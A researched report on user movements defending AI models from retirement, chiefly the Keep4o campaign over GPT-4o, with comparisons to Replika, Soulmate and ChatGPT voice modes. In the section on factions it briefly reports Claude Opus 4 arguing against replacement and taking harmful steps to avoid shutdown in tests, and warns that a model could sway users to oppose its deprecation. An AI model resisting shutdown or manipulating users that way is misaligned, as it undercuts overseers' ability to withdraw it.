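# Users who defend particular AI models against retirement or restriction

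## How models are retired and what a user constituency is

Companies that run AI chatbots regularly replace the models behind them. Most users move to the new version, some object, and a few organise to keep the old one. The best-documented case is Keep4o, a movement that formed in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, with GPT-5. The movement was still active in late 2026. Such loyalty may be only a strong consumer preference, or it may be something that could grow into organised support for one AI system against other people or rival systems.

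A model here is a trained AI system with its own characteristic behaviour. Most people use it through an app, while software developers use an API, which lets their own programs send requests to the model. The model consists of weights, the numbers it acquired in training, and anyone who has the weights can run it. Many model developers keep the weights private. Others publish them as open weights and then cannot withdraw the model, because other people have copies.

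### Why a successor can feel different

Two models can give the same correct answer in different ways. *Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) compared several models' explanations of the abbreviation HTTP. All were correct, but OpenAI's was terse, those from Anthropic's Claude and from Mistral used more bold type and emojis, and Claude's was the longest. *Feedback Forensics* defines a personality trait as any characteristic of a model's answers that sets it apart from other models and that people do not commonly count as a capability. Standard benchmarks don't measure such traits. A developer can therefore truthfully show that a new model beats its predecessor on the published tests, even if a user who valued the old model's manner finds the new one worse.

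Much of that manner comes from the later stages of training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes these stages. Engineers fine-tune a base model on a broad set of ideal answers, then apply reinforcement learning. In that last stage the model answers prompts, reward signals score the answers (for correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like them), and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The choice and weighting of these signals shape the model's behaviour. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o with a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with other changes that had each looked beneficial alone. Together, the changes made the model markedly sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them more than was accurate or good for them. OpenAI began rolling the update back within days.

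Models can pick up habits that their developers didn't choose. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models, starting with GPT-5.1, mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often. The cause was a reward that was meant to encourage an optional "Nerdy" style but also happened to favour metaphors about creatures. That style accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of their mentions of goblins, but the habit spread to responses that didn't use it. The habit appeared again in GPT-5.5, whose training had begun before engineers found the cause. Developers can presumably remove a habit by accident too, and the trait a user likes best may be one that nobody at the company specified.

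Research on the models' writing supports users' sense that models differ. Rudnicka (2026), in *Beyond "AI Language"*, compared an existing collection of texts by six models from 2024 with texts that six models from 2026 wrote from the same prompts. Style shifted between the generations, and each model had a distinct profile. The 2026 models used from about 1,200 to over 30,000 contractions per million words. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, asked AI models to name the source of a single text. Claude Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98% of texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but the best detector identified the exact version for only one of 1,792 texts by models released in 2026. Accuracy depended on how long a model had been public, so that failure is weak evidence that successive versions have similar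 styles.

However, users' impressions of a model can differ from its scores on a rubric. Keep4o users complained that newer models had lost their empathy. In *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) ran GPT-4o and two later OpenAI models through 14 scripted emotional conversations and had an AI judge score the 2,100 responses. Average empathy scores were between 8.73 and 8.83 out of 10 for all three models, with no significant difference. The later models recognised crises better but were less careful about giving advice. The newest model tested was GPT-5-mini, which is smaller than GPT-5, and the user's messages were fixed in advance, so the study does not show how GPT-5 felt to someone who had used GPT-4o for a year. It does suggest that users who complained about lost empathy were partly describing something else, perhaps tone or rhythm.

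### What can happen to a model

Developers use different labels for the stages of a model's life. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* page labels models active, legacy, deprecated or retired, while OpenAI labels them active, deprecated or shutdown. Six events matter to users.

| Event | What changes | Who decides | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deprecation | The model still works, but the developer advises against it and plans its end | Developer | Yes |
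| Retirement from an app | Users can no longer select the model | Developer | Yes, while the weights exist |
| Retirement for software developers | Requests through the API fail | Developer, or a cloud company on its own platform | Yes, while the weights exist |
| Deletion of weights | The holder can no longer run the model | Whoever holds the weights | No, unless another copy survives |
| Routing | A different model answers some messages | Developer, through an automatic system | Yes |
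| Restriction | The model stays in service with changed behaviour, new rules or fewer users | Developer or government | Yes, by whoever imposed it or by a court |

Notice periods vary widely. Anthropic promises API customers at least 60 days, and it announced on 23 November 2026 that Claude Opus 4.5 would be retired exactly 60 days later, on 22 January 2027. OpenAI's stated minimum is six months for generally available models, though previews may get two weeks, and safety or compliance concerns can shorten any of these periods. People who use only the app have had less notice. OpenAI gave users about two weeks' warning before it retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026.

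That retirement did not reach the API. OpenAI said in *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* that developers would keep access and that old conversations would continue on successor models. Eight months later, it announced that the remaining text versions would shut down on 14 January 2027, giving three months' notice rather than six. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) points out that developers could get the later ChatGPT version of GPT-4o only under the label chatgpt-4o-latest, which OpenAI removed on 17 February 2026. The most recent fixed version dates from November 2024, so users who moved to the API after that removal found an older version than the one they had been using.

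A retired model can remain available. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026 but kept it available to paying users of its app and, by request, to developers, according to the company's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. Anthropic has also promised to preserve the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that this went beyond anything he had seen from other AI companies. OpenAI's notices about GPT-4o contain no comparable promise, so its users are unsure whether the model could return later.

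Routing is harder to notice, because the user's chosen model stays on the menu. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced that the company would send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model whichever model the user had selected. Later that month, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that the switch works message by message and is temporary (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). For someone who confided in GPT-4o, the switch came when they most wanted that model. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* describes how OpenAI also stopped automatic model selection for free users and gave them a fast default model.

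### Why developers retire models

The reason Anthropic gives most plainly for retiring models is cost. Its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) says that the cost and complexity of keeping models available rise roughly in proportion to their number, so old models compete with new ones for capacity. It also acknowledges that some users find a specific model especially useful or compelling even when newer ones are more capable. When OpenAI (2026) announced GPT-4o's retirement from ChatGPT, it argued that retiring models let it concentrate on those most people use, and said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. It added that complaints about GPT-4o's first removal had shaped the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and that users could now adjust warmth and enthusiasm themselves.

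Safety and liability concerns can also lead companies to retire or restrict models. The April 2025 rollback withdrew one version of a model for safety reasons. Keeman and Keeman recount that Character.ai, a service for chatting with AI characters, barred everyone under 18 in October 2025 after lawsuits alleged that its chatbots had contributed to teenagers' suicides. At least nine American lawsuits have alleged that GPT-4o encouraged teenagers to end their lives. OpenAI mentioned neither these suits nor any safety fault in GPT-4o in its retirement notice, so their role in the decision can only be inferred.

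### From attachment to faction

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026), a study of Keep4o posts, distinguishes the two main reasons people defend a model. Relational attachment is a felt bond with the model as a companion or confidant. One student told OpenAI's chief executive that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". Instrumental dependence is reliance on a model for work or other practical tasks. A person who used GPT-4o in a creative business called its loss without notice "a huge blow to business". The two motives often mix, and the same person also described the model as a "partner".

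In 1970 the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished two responses to a worsening organisation, exit (leaving) and voice (staying and trying to change it). The posts Lai collected include examples of both. In "Maybe it's time I get used to Gemini", the user is considering exit to Google's chatbot, while "WE NEED GPT-4o BACK!!!!" is voice. In Hirschman's account, loyalty affects which response people choose. How hard it is to leave also matters, and earlier research on online platforms found collective protest more likely where a company decides alone and leaving is hard.

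Users have a stronger reason to protest (voice) rather than leave (exit) when a model is retired than when its price rises. A customer who leaves one phone company can get much the same service from another, but a user who leaves ChatGPT over GPT-4o can't get GPT-4o elsewhere, because no competitor has the weights. Wu makes the related point that other models are not an alternative if users cannot carry their established practices over to them. Exit is much easier when a model has open weights, since users can run a copy or find someone who does.

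Users can be committed to a model in four degrees that are easily confused. A preference is a person's choice among available models, which is all OpenAI's 0.1% figure measures. Attachment means that losing the model hurts, emotionally or practically. A user constituency is a group of users who act together to protect their access to a particular system. A faction is a lasting, organised group that backs one AI system in conflicts with other people or with backers of rival systems. Millions of people could be attached to a model without acting together to protect their access. A constituency could also consist largely of people who need the model for work but have no feelings for it.

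Five tests help to tell a faction from a constituency:

1. It outlasts refusal of its first demand. A campaign that dissolves once the company has said no was a protest.
2. It has leaders, members or money, so that someone can negotiate for it and call on people to act.
3. Its members bear costs. Posting under a hashtag takes a minute, whereas cancelling a useful subscription or paying a lawyer shows how much a person will give up.
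4. It presses public authorities, such as legislators, regulators or courts, and so tries to bind people who never used the model.
5. It opposes backers of rival systems, or sides with its system against other people's interests.

The most important of these tests for a faction is conflict with other people over the system itself. A group without it remains a constituency, however well it organises. Many patients' groups and tenants' associations endure, raise money, make sacrifices and lobby, and existing terms describe them adequately. A faction must also last, so two sets of fans who only insult each other online for a week are not factions.

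The distinction matters for safety because withdrawing a system is one of the checks that people have on it, and defenders make that check harder to use. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), a study of reactions to the switch to GPT-5, argues that providers may keep older versions in service to avoid backlash and lost customers, and that this can be risky when those versions have known safety weaknesses. Users may find such weaknesses hard to see. In one of Keeman and Keeman's scenarios, about a minor who self-harms, GPT-4o scored 3.6 out of 10 for recognising the crisis during the early disclosures, while GPT-5-mini never fell below 7.8. Keeman and Keeman also relay one researcher's warning that a model tuned for emotional attunement can influence its users to oppose its deprecation. Anthropic has reported that Claude Opus 4, in fictional tests, argued against its own replacement and, when it had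 no other option, took harmful steps to avoid shutdown. Human defenders could keep a model running even if it did none of this. The defenders are sometimes right, since a developer can misjudge a withdrawal as easily as a launch, and OpenAI conceded after the April 2025 update that real-world use exposes problems its own tests miss. A mistaken withdrawal is fairly easy to correct when the weights are preserved, which gives a developer in doubt a reason to withdraw the model first and hear objections afterwards.

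## The GPT-4o protests from August 2025 to December 2026

OpenAI introduced GPT-4o on 13 May 2024 as a model that people could talk to aloud. Users could interrupt it, and it laughed at their jokes. According to *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), a history of the campaign by the Chinese technology publication 量子位, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted only the word "her" that day. *Her* is a 2013 film about a man who falls in love with an AI's voice. GPT-4o then served as ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, the longest run in Wu's count, which excludes the original model.

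### The first removal and its reversal

OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, and its presenters asked GPT-4o to write its own eulogy during the demonstration. The release notes, which the software blogger Willison (2025) quoted the next day, listed eight older models that OpenAI was retiring at once. Anyone who reopened an old GPT-4o conversation got answers from GPT-5. Users had no notice period, because each account lost the old models as soon as it received GPT-5.

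Complaints soon filled ChatGPT's main forum on Reddit. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes some users who had lost a working routine or suspected that ChatGPT now sent their questions to cheaper models, and others who felt bereft. In a post with 10,000 upvotes, one user accused OpenAI of "the biggest bait-and-switch in AI history" and credited GPT-4o with helping them through anxiety and depression. OpenAI had also removed GPT-4.5 and o3, a model built for step-by-step reasoning, so people with no particular attachment to GPT-4o also had reasons to complain.

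OpenAI quickly reversed its decision. Around midday in California on 8 August, Altman wrote on Reddit, "ok, we hear you all on 4o". He said that Plus subscribers could keep choosing GPT-4o and that the company would watch usage before deciding how long to offer older models. That Sunday he confirmed that GPT-4o would return. Government Technology reported in *How many people have signed a petition to bring back GPT-4o?* (2026) that the reversal took under 24 hours, while campaigners say it took 48, perhaps because some people date the reversal to Altman's first reply and others to the model's reappearance.

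Altman also wrote that people's attachment to specific AI models seemed "different and stronger" than their attachment to earlier technologies. He called it a mistake to suddenly withdraw models that users depended on in their work. He was apologizing for how OpenAI had removed the models, which left the company free to try again. OpenAI restored GPT-4o conditionally, only for paying users, and would monitor how many of them used it.

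### Routing and the assurances of autumn 2025

The next dispute began in late September, when subscribers noticed other models replying in chats where they had selected GPT-4o. OpenAI had announced on 2 September that it would route sensitive conversations to other models, and Nick Turley confirmed on 27 September that it was doing so. In a Change.org petition, *Keep GPT‑4o as a Separate Legacy Model*, paying users said OpenAI's support staff had told them the switching was expected behaviour. They wanted "No forced routing. No hidden switches." They complained that OpenAI had restored GPT-4o as an option and then sent some of their messages to other models.

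Much of what Altman told users that autumn is known from the campaign's own documents, chiefly the *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026). By that account, he conceded on 14 October that the new restrictions had been too tight and promised adults more freedom from December. In a livestream on 29 October, he said that OpenAI had "no plans to sunset 4o". When a user asked whether adults would get older models back without rerouting, he answered "Yes". Campaigners also quote a promise of "plenty of notice" before any retirement, although their documents differ on whether he first made it in August or October.

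The first of these assurances committed OpenAI to little, because having no plans in October did not prevent it from making some by January. The "Yes" was about routing and gave no date. The promise of notice was the most concrete assurance and the easiest to check later.

In November OpenAI told software developers that it would withdraw chatgpt-4o-latest. OpenAI's *Deprecations* dates that notice to 18 November, ten days earlier than the press release does. VentureBeat reported then that OpenAI had announced no schedule for removing GPT-4o from ChatGPT itself. The campaigners later described this as a false assurance from a spokesperson, but the lack of an announced schedule was not a promise to keep the model. Still, a subscriber reading the news in November would have had little reason to expect a removal within three months. According to the supporters' website Keep4o, OpenAI also emailed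 users in December to say GPT-4o would stay on the web even if developers lost it, which would be the firmest assurance the company gave if the email was that definite.

Relations between campaigners and OpenAI's staff also worsened. On 6 November an employee who posts as roon wrote, "4o is an insufficiently aligned model and I hope it dies soon", and later deleted the post. Campaigners quoted it for months as proof that the company had contempt for them.

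### Retirement from ChatGPT in February 2026

On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February. Supporters revived a petition from April 2025, months before the first removal, called "Please Keep GPT-4o Available on ChatGPT". PiunikaWeb found more than 13,000 signatures on it on 2 February, and a few days after the retirement it had 21,900. Users on a Reddit forum for ChatGPT complaints also planned street protests in San Francisco and other cities for four days in early February.

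When Altman was a guest on the technology talk show TBPN on 6 February, one of the hosts told him that thousands of messages about GPT-4o were arriving in the live chat. Fortune (2026) reported that he did not directly address the model's retirement, but said that relationships with chatbots were "something now we got to worry about more". Supporters of the model thought he was describing them as a problem.

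In a press release on 10 February, the campaigners demanded access to GPT-4o in the app, publication of the text-only weights, and a signed apology from OpenAI's leaders. They asked the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law, and the Senate's banking committee to investigate the company. They also threatened that users worldwide would cancel their subscriptions on 13 February if OpenAI had not met the demands by the night before. In Hirschman's terms, they used the threat of exit to strengthen their voice. Some users posted screenshots of their cancellations. The campaign's later summary of its efforts counts posts, testimonies and countries, but gives no figure for cancelled subscriptions.

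OpenAI retired GPT-4o on schedule despite the protests, but let customers on its business, enterprise and education plans keep using it inside custom GPTs until 3 April. Custom GPTs are versions of ChatGPT that customers set up for particular tasks. Organisations that had built something on the model therefore got seven more weeks than individuals who had done much the same thing informally. OpenAI also removed GPT-5.1, one of the two successors it said it had shaped in response to GPT-4o's users, from ChatGPT on 11 March, less than a month after GPT-4o.

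### The campaign after the retirement

On 28 February just over thirty people held a vigil outside OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco. According to 量子位, they carried signs, brought several hundred paper cranes and put up messages from users about how GPT-4o had helped them in daily life. In May supporters marked the model's "birthday" with a looping video on a billboard in Times Square, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, but some users still refuse to let it die*.

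The main petition gained nearly 9,000 signatures in about two weeks around the retirement, then about 2,000 in the eight months that followed. Change.org's *4o* topic page showed 23,689 supporters in May, and the count on 11 October was 23,930. Few people withdraw a signature, so the total shows how many people once objected but is a poor guide to how many were still campaigning in October. The vigil, which people had to give up an evening or take a flight to attend, drew roughly one person for every 700 who had signed by then.

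The petitions for the weights were much smaller. *Save GPT-4o*, created on 1 February, called for OpenAI to release the weights and architecture under a licence for non-commercial research. It had 463 signatures in May and 472 in October. These counts understate interest in the idea because supporters had split their signatures among several petitions. *Open Source GPT-4o*, whose organisers described the model as assistive technology for neurodivergent people, passed 999 signatures. In an update titled *999*, its organiser Damore told signers that the group was turning to assistants that people could run on their own computers. A separate petition, *Demand OpenAI Preserve Permanent Access to GPT-4o for Paid Subscribers*, had 1,196 signatures. Many people presumably signed more than one petition, so the totals cannot be added together.

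Even so, far more people wanted the model back in the app than wanted its weights. Among the #keep4o posts that made an explicit demand between August 2025 and March 2026, Wu found that 42% called for access and 3.5% for long-term preservation or independent use, a category that includes open weights. One likely reason is that few people who use a chat app could run a large model themselves. The organisers of *Save GPT-4o* asked in the same document for a "Legacy Interface" for people who cannot code.

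The later proposals came from smaller groups and were more detailed. In May the #Keep4o Community (2026) sent OpenAI a "case file" that asked it to restore GPT-4o for paying users or sell them access as an add-on. The add-on would give subscribers 50,000 tokens (the fragments of text that models process) a day at the basic level and 200,000 at the higher one. OpenAI would freeze the model, so there would be no further training costs. The group requested a written answer within three weeks and wrote that OpenAI had answered none of its earlier approaches. 量子位 reported in October that the company still had not responded.

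At the end of July a coalition called opensource4o, led by a digital rights organisation in Austria, asked OpenAI to release the weights of the March 2025 version of GPT-4o under Apache 2.0, a licence that permits commercial use. It argued that OpenAI itself, in its safety report of August 2024, had rated the model low risk for cybersecurity, biological threats and autonomous behaviour. This is a reasonable argument about those three dangers, but the families suing OpenAI allege a different harm, the effect of long conversations on vulnerable users. The choice of version is also awkward, because the timeline on Keep4o attributes the model's sycophancy to an update of 28 March 2025, although OpenAI attributes it to its April update. If OpenAI would not publish the weights, the coalition wanted it to at least promise publicly not to delete them.

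On 7 October a long-standing supporter who posts as BlueBeba proposed that OpenAI adopt an archive policy for retired models and publish GPT-4o's weights under it. He did not ask for the training data, methods or internal tools, and compared this to keeping a finished dish without demanding the recipe. He also objected that OpenAI was retiring the model as obsolete while treating it as too valuable ever to release.

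量子位 describes the sequence as a retreat in which supporters first wanted the model back, then wanted OpenAI to stop passing off other models as it, then wanted the weights opened, and finally asked only that OpenAI not delete them. The campaigners' own documents show the same general direction, with exceptions. The February petition already included the words "Do not delete the 4-series", and in the May case file campaigners went back to asking for access. The licence they wanted also grew broader between February and July. Publishing the weights would be a larger concession than restoring a menu option in that OpenAI could never take it back, though it would have lower running costs, which may be why supporters saw it as the more modest request.

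A promise to preserve the weights is a small demand. A developer on OpenAI's forum, in *Developer api/concern gpt-4*, asked for even less. He accepted that newer systems replace older ones and did not request continued access. He wanted to know whether OpenAI stores or deletes a retired model's weights.

### What remained of GPT-4o in December 2026

By early December 2026, ChatGPT users had been without GPT-4o for almost ten months, but developers could still send requests to two versions of it. OpenAI had withdrawn the others in stages. On 22 April it gave six months' notice that the oldest version, gpt-4o-2024-05-13, would shut down on 23 October, along with other old models. OpenAI said this would improve reliability and make it easier for developers to choose a model. The version's name contains the date of GPT-4o's debut, so its end had some meaning for supporters, and the campaign trended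 again on X in the weeks before the shutdown date. By November the version was no longer on OpenAI's list of upcoming shutdowns.

On 14 October, a week after BlueBeba's proposal, OpenAI announced that it would shut down the two remaining versions, from August and November 2024, on 14 January 2027. It recommended GPT-6 Luna as the replacement. Copies that customers had fine-tuned will stop working on the same day, and several related speech and transcription models will be shut down in January and February. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) notes that OpenAI did not explain why this notice was shorter than its policy promises.

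Some customers may keep access after January. Under OpenAI's policy, some developers may be able to arrange dedicated computing capacity for a model after its shutdown through the sales team. This option is much better suited to a company maintaining a product than to someone who misses a confidant.

### OpenAI's reasons and the movement's replies

OpenAI and the campaigners disagree about what the August reversal meant. In its January notice, OpenAI said that some Plus and Pro subscribers had needed "more time to transition key use cases", such as generating creative ideas, and had preferred GPT-4o's warmth. By this account, the reversal was an extension, which OpenAI ended once, in its view, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 met those needs and nearly everyone had switched. OpenAI also acknowledged in the notice that some users would find the loss frustrating.

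The campaigners took the same reversal as a commitment and had renewed their subscriptions because of it. The #keep4o movement called the retirement a "calculated breach of trust" and alleged that OpenAI had used false assurances to keep subscribers over the holiday season while already planning to remove the model. Altman's August remark about watching usage is consistent with an extension, but his October remarks gave subscribers good reason to expect more than fifteen days' notice.

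The charge of deliberate deception is harder to sustain, because it requires OpenAI to have decided on the retirement by October, and the evidence for this in the press release is mainly a sequence of dates. The campaigners also noted that Senator Elizabeth Warren had asked OpenAI for financial information the day before the January notice, with a deadline of 13 February. That was also the retirement date, but the overlap is weak evidence of a connection. OpenAI could have changed its plans after two new models came out in November and December, which would explain the same facts.

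The campaigners have the better case on OpenAI's broken promise of notice. After the first backlash, *Platformer* had advised AI companies to give people several months to move between models. OpenAI normally gives developers that long, but it gave its app users about two weeks, including those who had already protested about too little notice.

The movement also rejected OpenAI's 0.1% figure, because the total included free users who could not select GPT-4o. It denied that the successors were equivalent, describing GPT-5.1 as colder and more "managed". It answered suggestions that attachment to GPT-4o was unhealthy by saying that many disabled and neurodivergent users relied on the model as a "cognitive bridge" for organising thoughts and dealing with other people, and that OpenAI had itself advertised the emotional connection it now treated as a danger. Altman's "her" post gives the point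 about marketing some support. The marketing shows that OpenAI shares responsibility for the attachment, but it doesn't settle whether the attachment was good for people.

The May proposal for a paid tier responded to the argument about focus by offering OpenAI a way to cover the cost of serving a small group. The fee could pay for computing, but not necessarily for the staff needed to maintain an ageing model, watch for misuse and respond when it harmed someone. Wu notes that OpenAI listed less "unhealthy" emotional reliance among GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o, but the company did not include emotional reliance in its reasons for the retirement. The movement was therefore arguing partly against a safety case that OpenAI had never formally made.

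### Why the first protest succeeded and the second failed

The same company withdrew the same model twice, and users protested both times. The circumstances were otherwise quite different.

| | August 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Notice to app users | None | 15 days |
| Share of users | The default until that day, in a service with 700 million weekly users; OpenAI published no share | 0.1% of users chose it each day, by OpenAI's disputed figure |
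| Successor models | GPT-5, released the same day | GPT-5.2, two months old, with controls for warmth and tone |
| Lawsuits over GPT-4o | Families began suing that month | Several, including seven filed in November 2025 |
| Outcome | Back within days, for paying users only | Retired on schedule; some organisations kept it until 3 April |

Every condition in the table had changed in a way that made it easier for OpenAI to retire the model or riskier to keep it. Users had some warning. Fewer of them chose the model, so fewer subscriptions were at stake. The replacement had been in use for two months, and the lawsuits had given OpenAI a reason to retire the model. Any one or combination of these changes could explain the second outcome. Two events are too few to tell which changes mattered, or whether the protest would have succeeded in February if OpenAI had again given no notice.

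The comparison weakens some simpler explanations, including the idea that the larger protest wins. Posts under the #keep4o hashtag peaked around the February retirement, when the campaign lost. These counts probably understate the August protest, because the hashtag was new then and much of the early anger was on Reddit. But the February protest was clearly large, and the campaigners were better organised by then, with a press release, a list of demands and a date for a mass cancellation. This did not make up for whatever else had changed since August.

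The claim that OpenAI acted in ignorance may be true of August 2025, when Altman seemed surprised by how strongly users felt. By February 2026, he had written publicly about those feelings and the company had designed features around them.

OpenAI could evidently still run GPT-4o when it removed the model from its consumer app. It had offered GPT-4o beside its successors for six months, and it kept selling developers access for the rest of 2026. Those continued sales also make it unlikely that OpenAI considered the model too dangerous for anyone to use. The company could still have worried more about a consumer app, where it deals directly with vulnerable people, than about developers who build their own products and take on some of the responsibility.

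Usage was low in February partly because of how OpenAI had settled the first dispute. The company brought GPT-4o back as an option for subscribers, kept GPT-5 as the default for everyone, and sent some GPT-4o conversations to other models. These terms were bound to reduce GPT-4o's share of usage, whatever its users thought of it. People who joined ChatGPT after August 2025 started with GPT-5, and most would never have tried GPT-4o, so the campaign had few ways to gain supporters beyond those it already had.

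## Other withdrawn models and what their users obtained

Users defended other AI products against their makers both before and after GPT-4o. Some companies removed a single feature and others a whole service, and what users got back also varied widely.

| What the company withdrew | Who objected | What they did | What they obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erotic roleplay in Replika, a companion app (February 2023) | Paying users | Complained on Reddit and to the company | Its return in March 2023, for people who had joined before February |
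| Soulmate, another companion app (September 2023) | Its users | Said goodbye, or rebuilt their companions elsewhere | No continued service |
| Claude 3 Sonnet (July 2025) | Enthusiasts in San Francisco | Held a mock funeral | No continued access |
| GPT-4.5 (August 2025, then June 2026) | ChatGPT subscribers | Joined the complaints about GPT-5 | About ten more months, on the most expensive plan |
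| ChatGPT's Standard Voice Mode (planned for September 2025, now December 2026) | Users who disliked its replacement | Posted complaints and started petitions | A delay of fifteen months |
| Claude Opus 3 (January 2026) | Anthropic mentioned no protest | Many had praised the model | Continued access for paying users |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2026) | Users of Google's developer forum | Appealed to Google | A link to a feedback form |

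### Two companion apps in 2023

Replika gives each user one AI companion, which the user names and which remembers some of their earlier conversations. Its maker, Luka, offered erotic roleplay to paying users, then began blocking it in early February 2023. Around the same time, Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka to stop using Italians' data, citing risks to children and emotionally fragile people. The companions remained available but refused sexual advances that they had accepted a week earlier. Many users felt that their companion had lost its personality, and moderators of the main Replika forum on Reddit posted details of suicide-prevention services.

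Reuters reported in March 2023 that Luka had relented and would let anyone who had joined before 1 February switch back to the 30 January version. Luka's chief executive, Eugenia Kuyda, wrote that these users would get their partners back "exactly the way they were". Luka did not offer the option to people who joined later, so the group with a stake in the old version could only shrink.

Some dissatisfied Replika users had moved to Soulmate, a smaller rival. In September 2023 its owner announced that the app would close at the end of the month. Soulmate's users would soon have nobody to petition, unlike Replika's users, who had dealt with a company that wanted to keep them as customers.

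Jaime Banks, a communication researcher at Syracuse University, collected accounts of the closure from 58 users for *Deletion, departure, death* (2024). Their reactions ranged from indifference to mourning. Some saw the closure as an app going out of business, and others as the death or departure of someone they loved. Some told their companion what was going to happen and said goodbye, and others tried to recreate theirs on another service. A sample of 58 volunteers can't show how common each reaction was.

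That disagreement affects what users do next. People who think of a companion as a character run by software can move the character elsewhere, an option Hirschman calls exit. Those who think the companion is the model itself can't move it, so they can only try to persuade the developer.

### ChatGPT's Standard Voice Mode

Standard Voice Mode is a way of talking to ChatGPT rather than a model. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Live*, the original voice feature used three models in sequence. One turned the user's speech into text, a language model wrote the reply, and a third read it aloud. OpenAI has changed the language model more than once since the feature launched in 2023, and its recent example of the mode uses GPT-5.5. Users' loyalty to Standard Voice has therefore continued through several changes of language model.

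OpenAI first planned to retire Standard voice mode on 9 September 2025, after 30 days' notice, in favour of Advanced Voice. TechRadar's *ChatGPT users complain about losing Standard voice mode* describes the replacement as faster and more expressive. But one Reddit user, who had spent more than a year with the Standard voice called Cove and found its calm and consistency comforting, compared Advanced Voice to a melodramatic stage actor. Others had practical objections. In *Concern*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user complained that custom actions, which connect a custom GPT to other software, did not work in the new mode and that this broke "entire workflows".

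OpenAI changed course on the planned retirement date. In a notice reproduced in TechRadar's *OpenAI brings back Standard Voice Mode after ChatGPT users pushed back hard*, the company called Standard Voice "special to many" and said it would stay available while OpenAI addressed some of the feedback in Advanced Voice. *Keep ChatGPT's Standard Voice Mode & All 9 Original Voices PERMANENT*, a petition with several hundred signatures, credited users' pressure for the pause but asked for a permanent commitment.

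On 10 November 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire both Standard and Advanced Voice on 11 December. Their replacement is Live, which uses a model called GPT-Live that can listen while it speaks. The retirement includes Advanced, which OpenAI had promised in 2025 to improve, although *OpenAI is sunsetting ChatGPT Advanced and Standard voice next month* (McNeal, 2026) reports that Advanced will keep handling live video and screen sharing until Live can. OpenAI's help page, *ChatGPT Voice*, still gives 11 December as the date and says that anyone using an older mode will move to Live automatically.

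OpenAI again argues mainly from usage numbers, saying that voice use has nearly doubled since it introduced GPT-Live in July and that virtually everyone who uses voice now uses Live. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Sets Dec. 11 Cutoff for ChatGPT's Advanced and Standard Voice* (2026) notes that the company published neither total audience figures nor how it measured the increase. OpenAI acknowledges that some people used to the older modes may find the change difficult.

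The opposition this time is small but organised. A business owner who pays for ChatGPT Pro and founded a Reddit community of more than 1,100 members started the petition *Keep ChatGPT Standard Voice Mode & All 9 Voices Permanent* (2026). OpenAI's help page still lists all nine voices named in the petition, so the dispute is about pacing, turn-taking and the depth of the answers.

The organiser also gives supporters written guidelines, advising them not to centre their messages on ChatGPT as a spouse or only companion, claim that they cannot cope without a voice, or threaten self-harm. The organiser reasons that because OpenAI has spoken publicly about unhealthy reliance on AI, such messages would turn a dispute about a product into one about safety. The organiser advises supporters to write instead about their work, accessibility, and whether the loss would affect their subscription or their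 employer's choice of AI supplier.

The guidelines' advice is sensible for a campaign, but it makes the campaign's public messages weaker evidence of why people joined, because some members may have feelings they were asked to play down. TechRadar's *'I'm beyond disappointed because ChatGPT means a lot to me'*, published the day after OpenAI's announcement, takes its headline from a complaint of the kind the guidelines discourage.

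### Three models whose defenders obtained less

Anthropic retired Claude 3 Sonnet on 21 July 2025, after giving developers six months' notice. WIRED reported that about 200 people then held a funeral for the model in a San Francisco warehouse, where mannequins represented various Claude models and guests gave eulogies. The event was partly a joke, and more a memorial than a campaign for the model's return. Anthropic did not bring the model back.

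Some users admired GPT-4.5's writing, but the model was very expensive to run. When OpenAI launched it in February 2025, it charged developers $75 per million input tokens, thirty times the price of GPT-4o. It withdrew the model from the API that July, arguing that a much cheaper one performed about as well on many tasks. When OpenAI restored older models to ChatGPT in August, it offered GPT-4.5 only to Pro subscribers, who paid $200 a month, and Altman explained that the model used a lot of GPUs, the chips that run AI. OpenAI retired GPT-4.5 in June 2026, four months after it removed the cheaper GPT-4o. Running costs alone therefore cannot explain why OpenAI kept GPT-4.5 longer. OpenAI may have found it easier to keep serving a small group on an expensive plan, and the lawsuits concerned GPT-4o.

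There is little evidence of a Gemini movement. In *The Hidden Cost of Forced Deprecation*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user asked Google to keep Gemini 2.5 Pro online and called its reasoning, creative depth and manner irreplaceable. The only person to reply sympathised and suggested the official feedback form. The user took Keep4o as a model, having seen a submission about it among the written contributions to a United Nations dialogue on AI governance, and accused Google of repeating OpenAI's "bait-and-switch".

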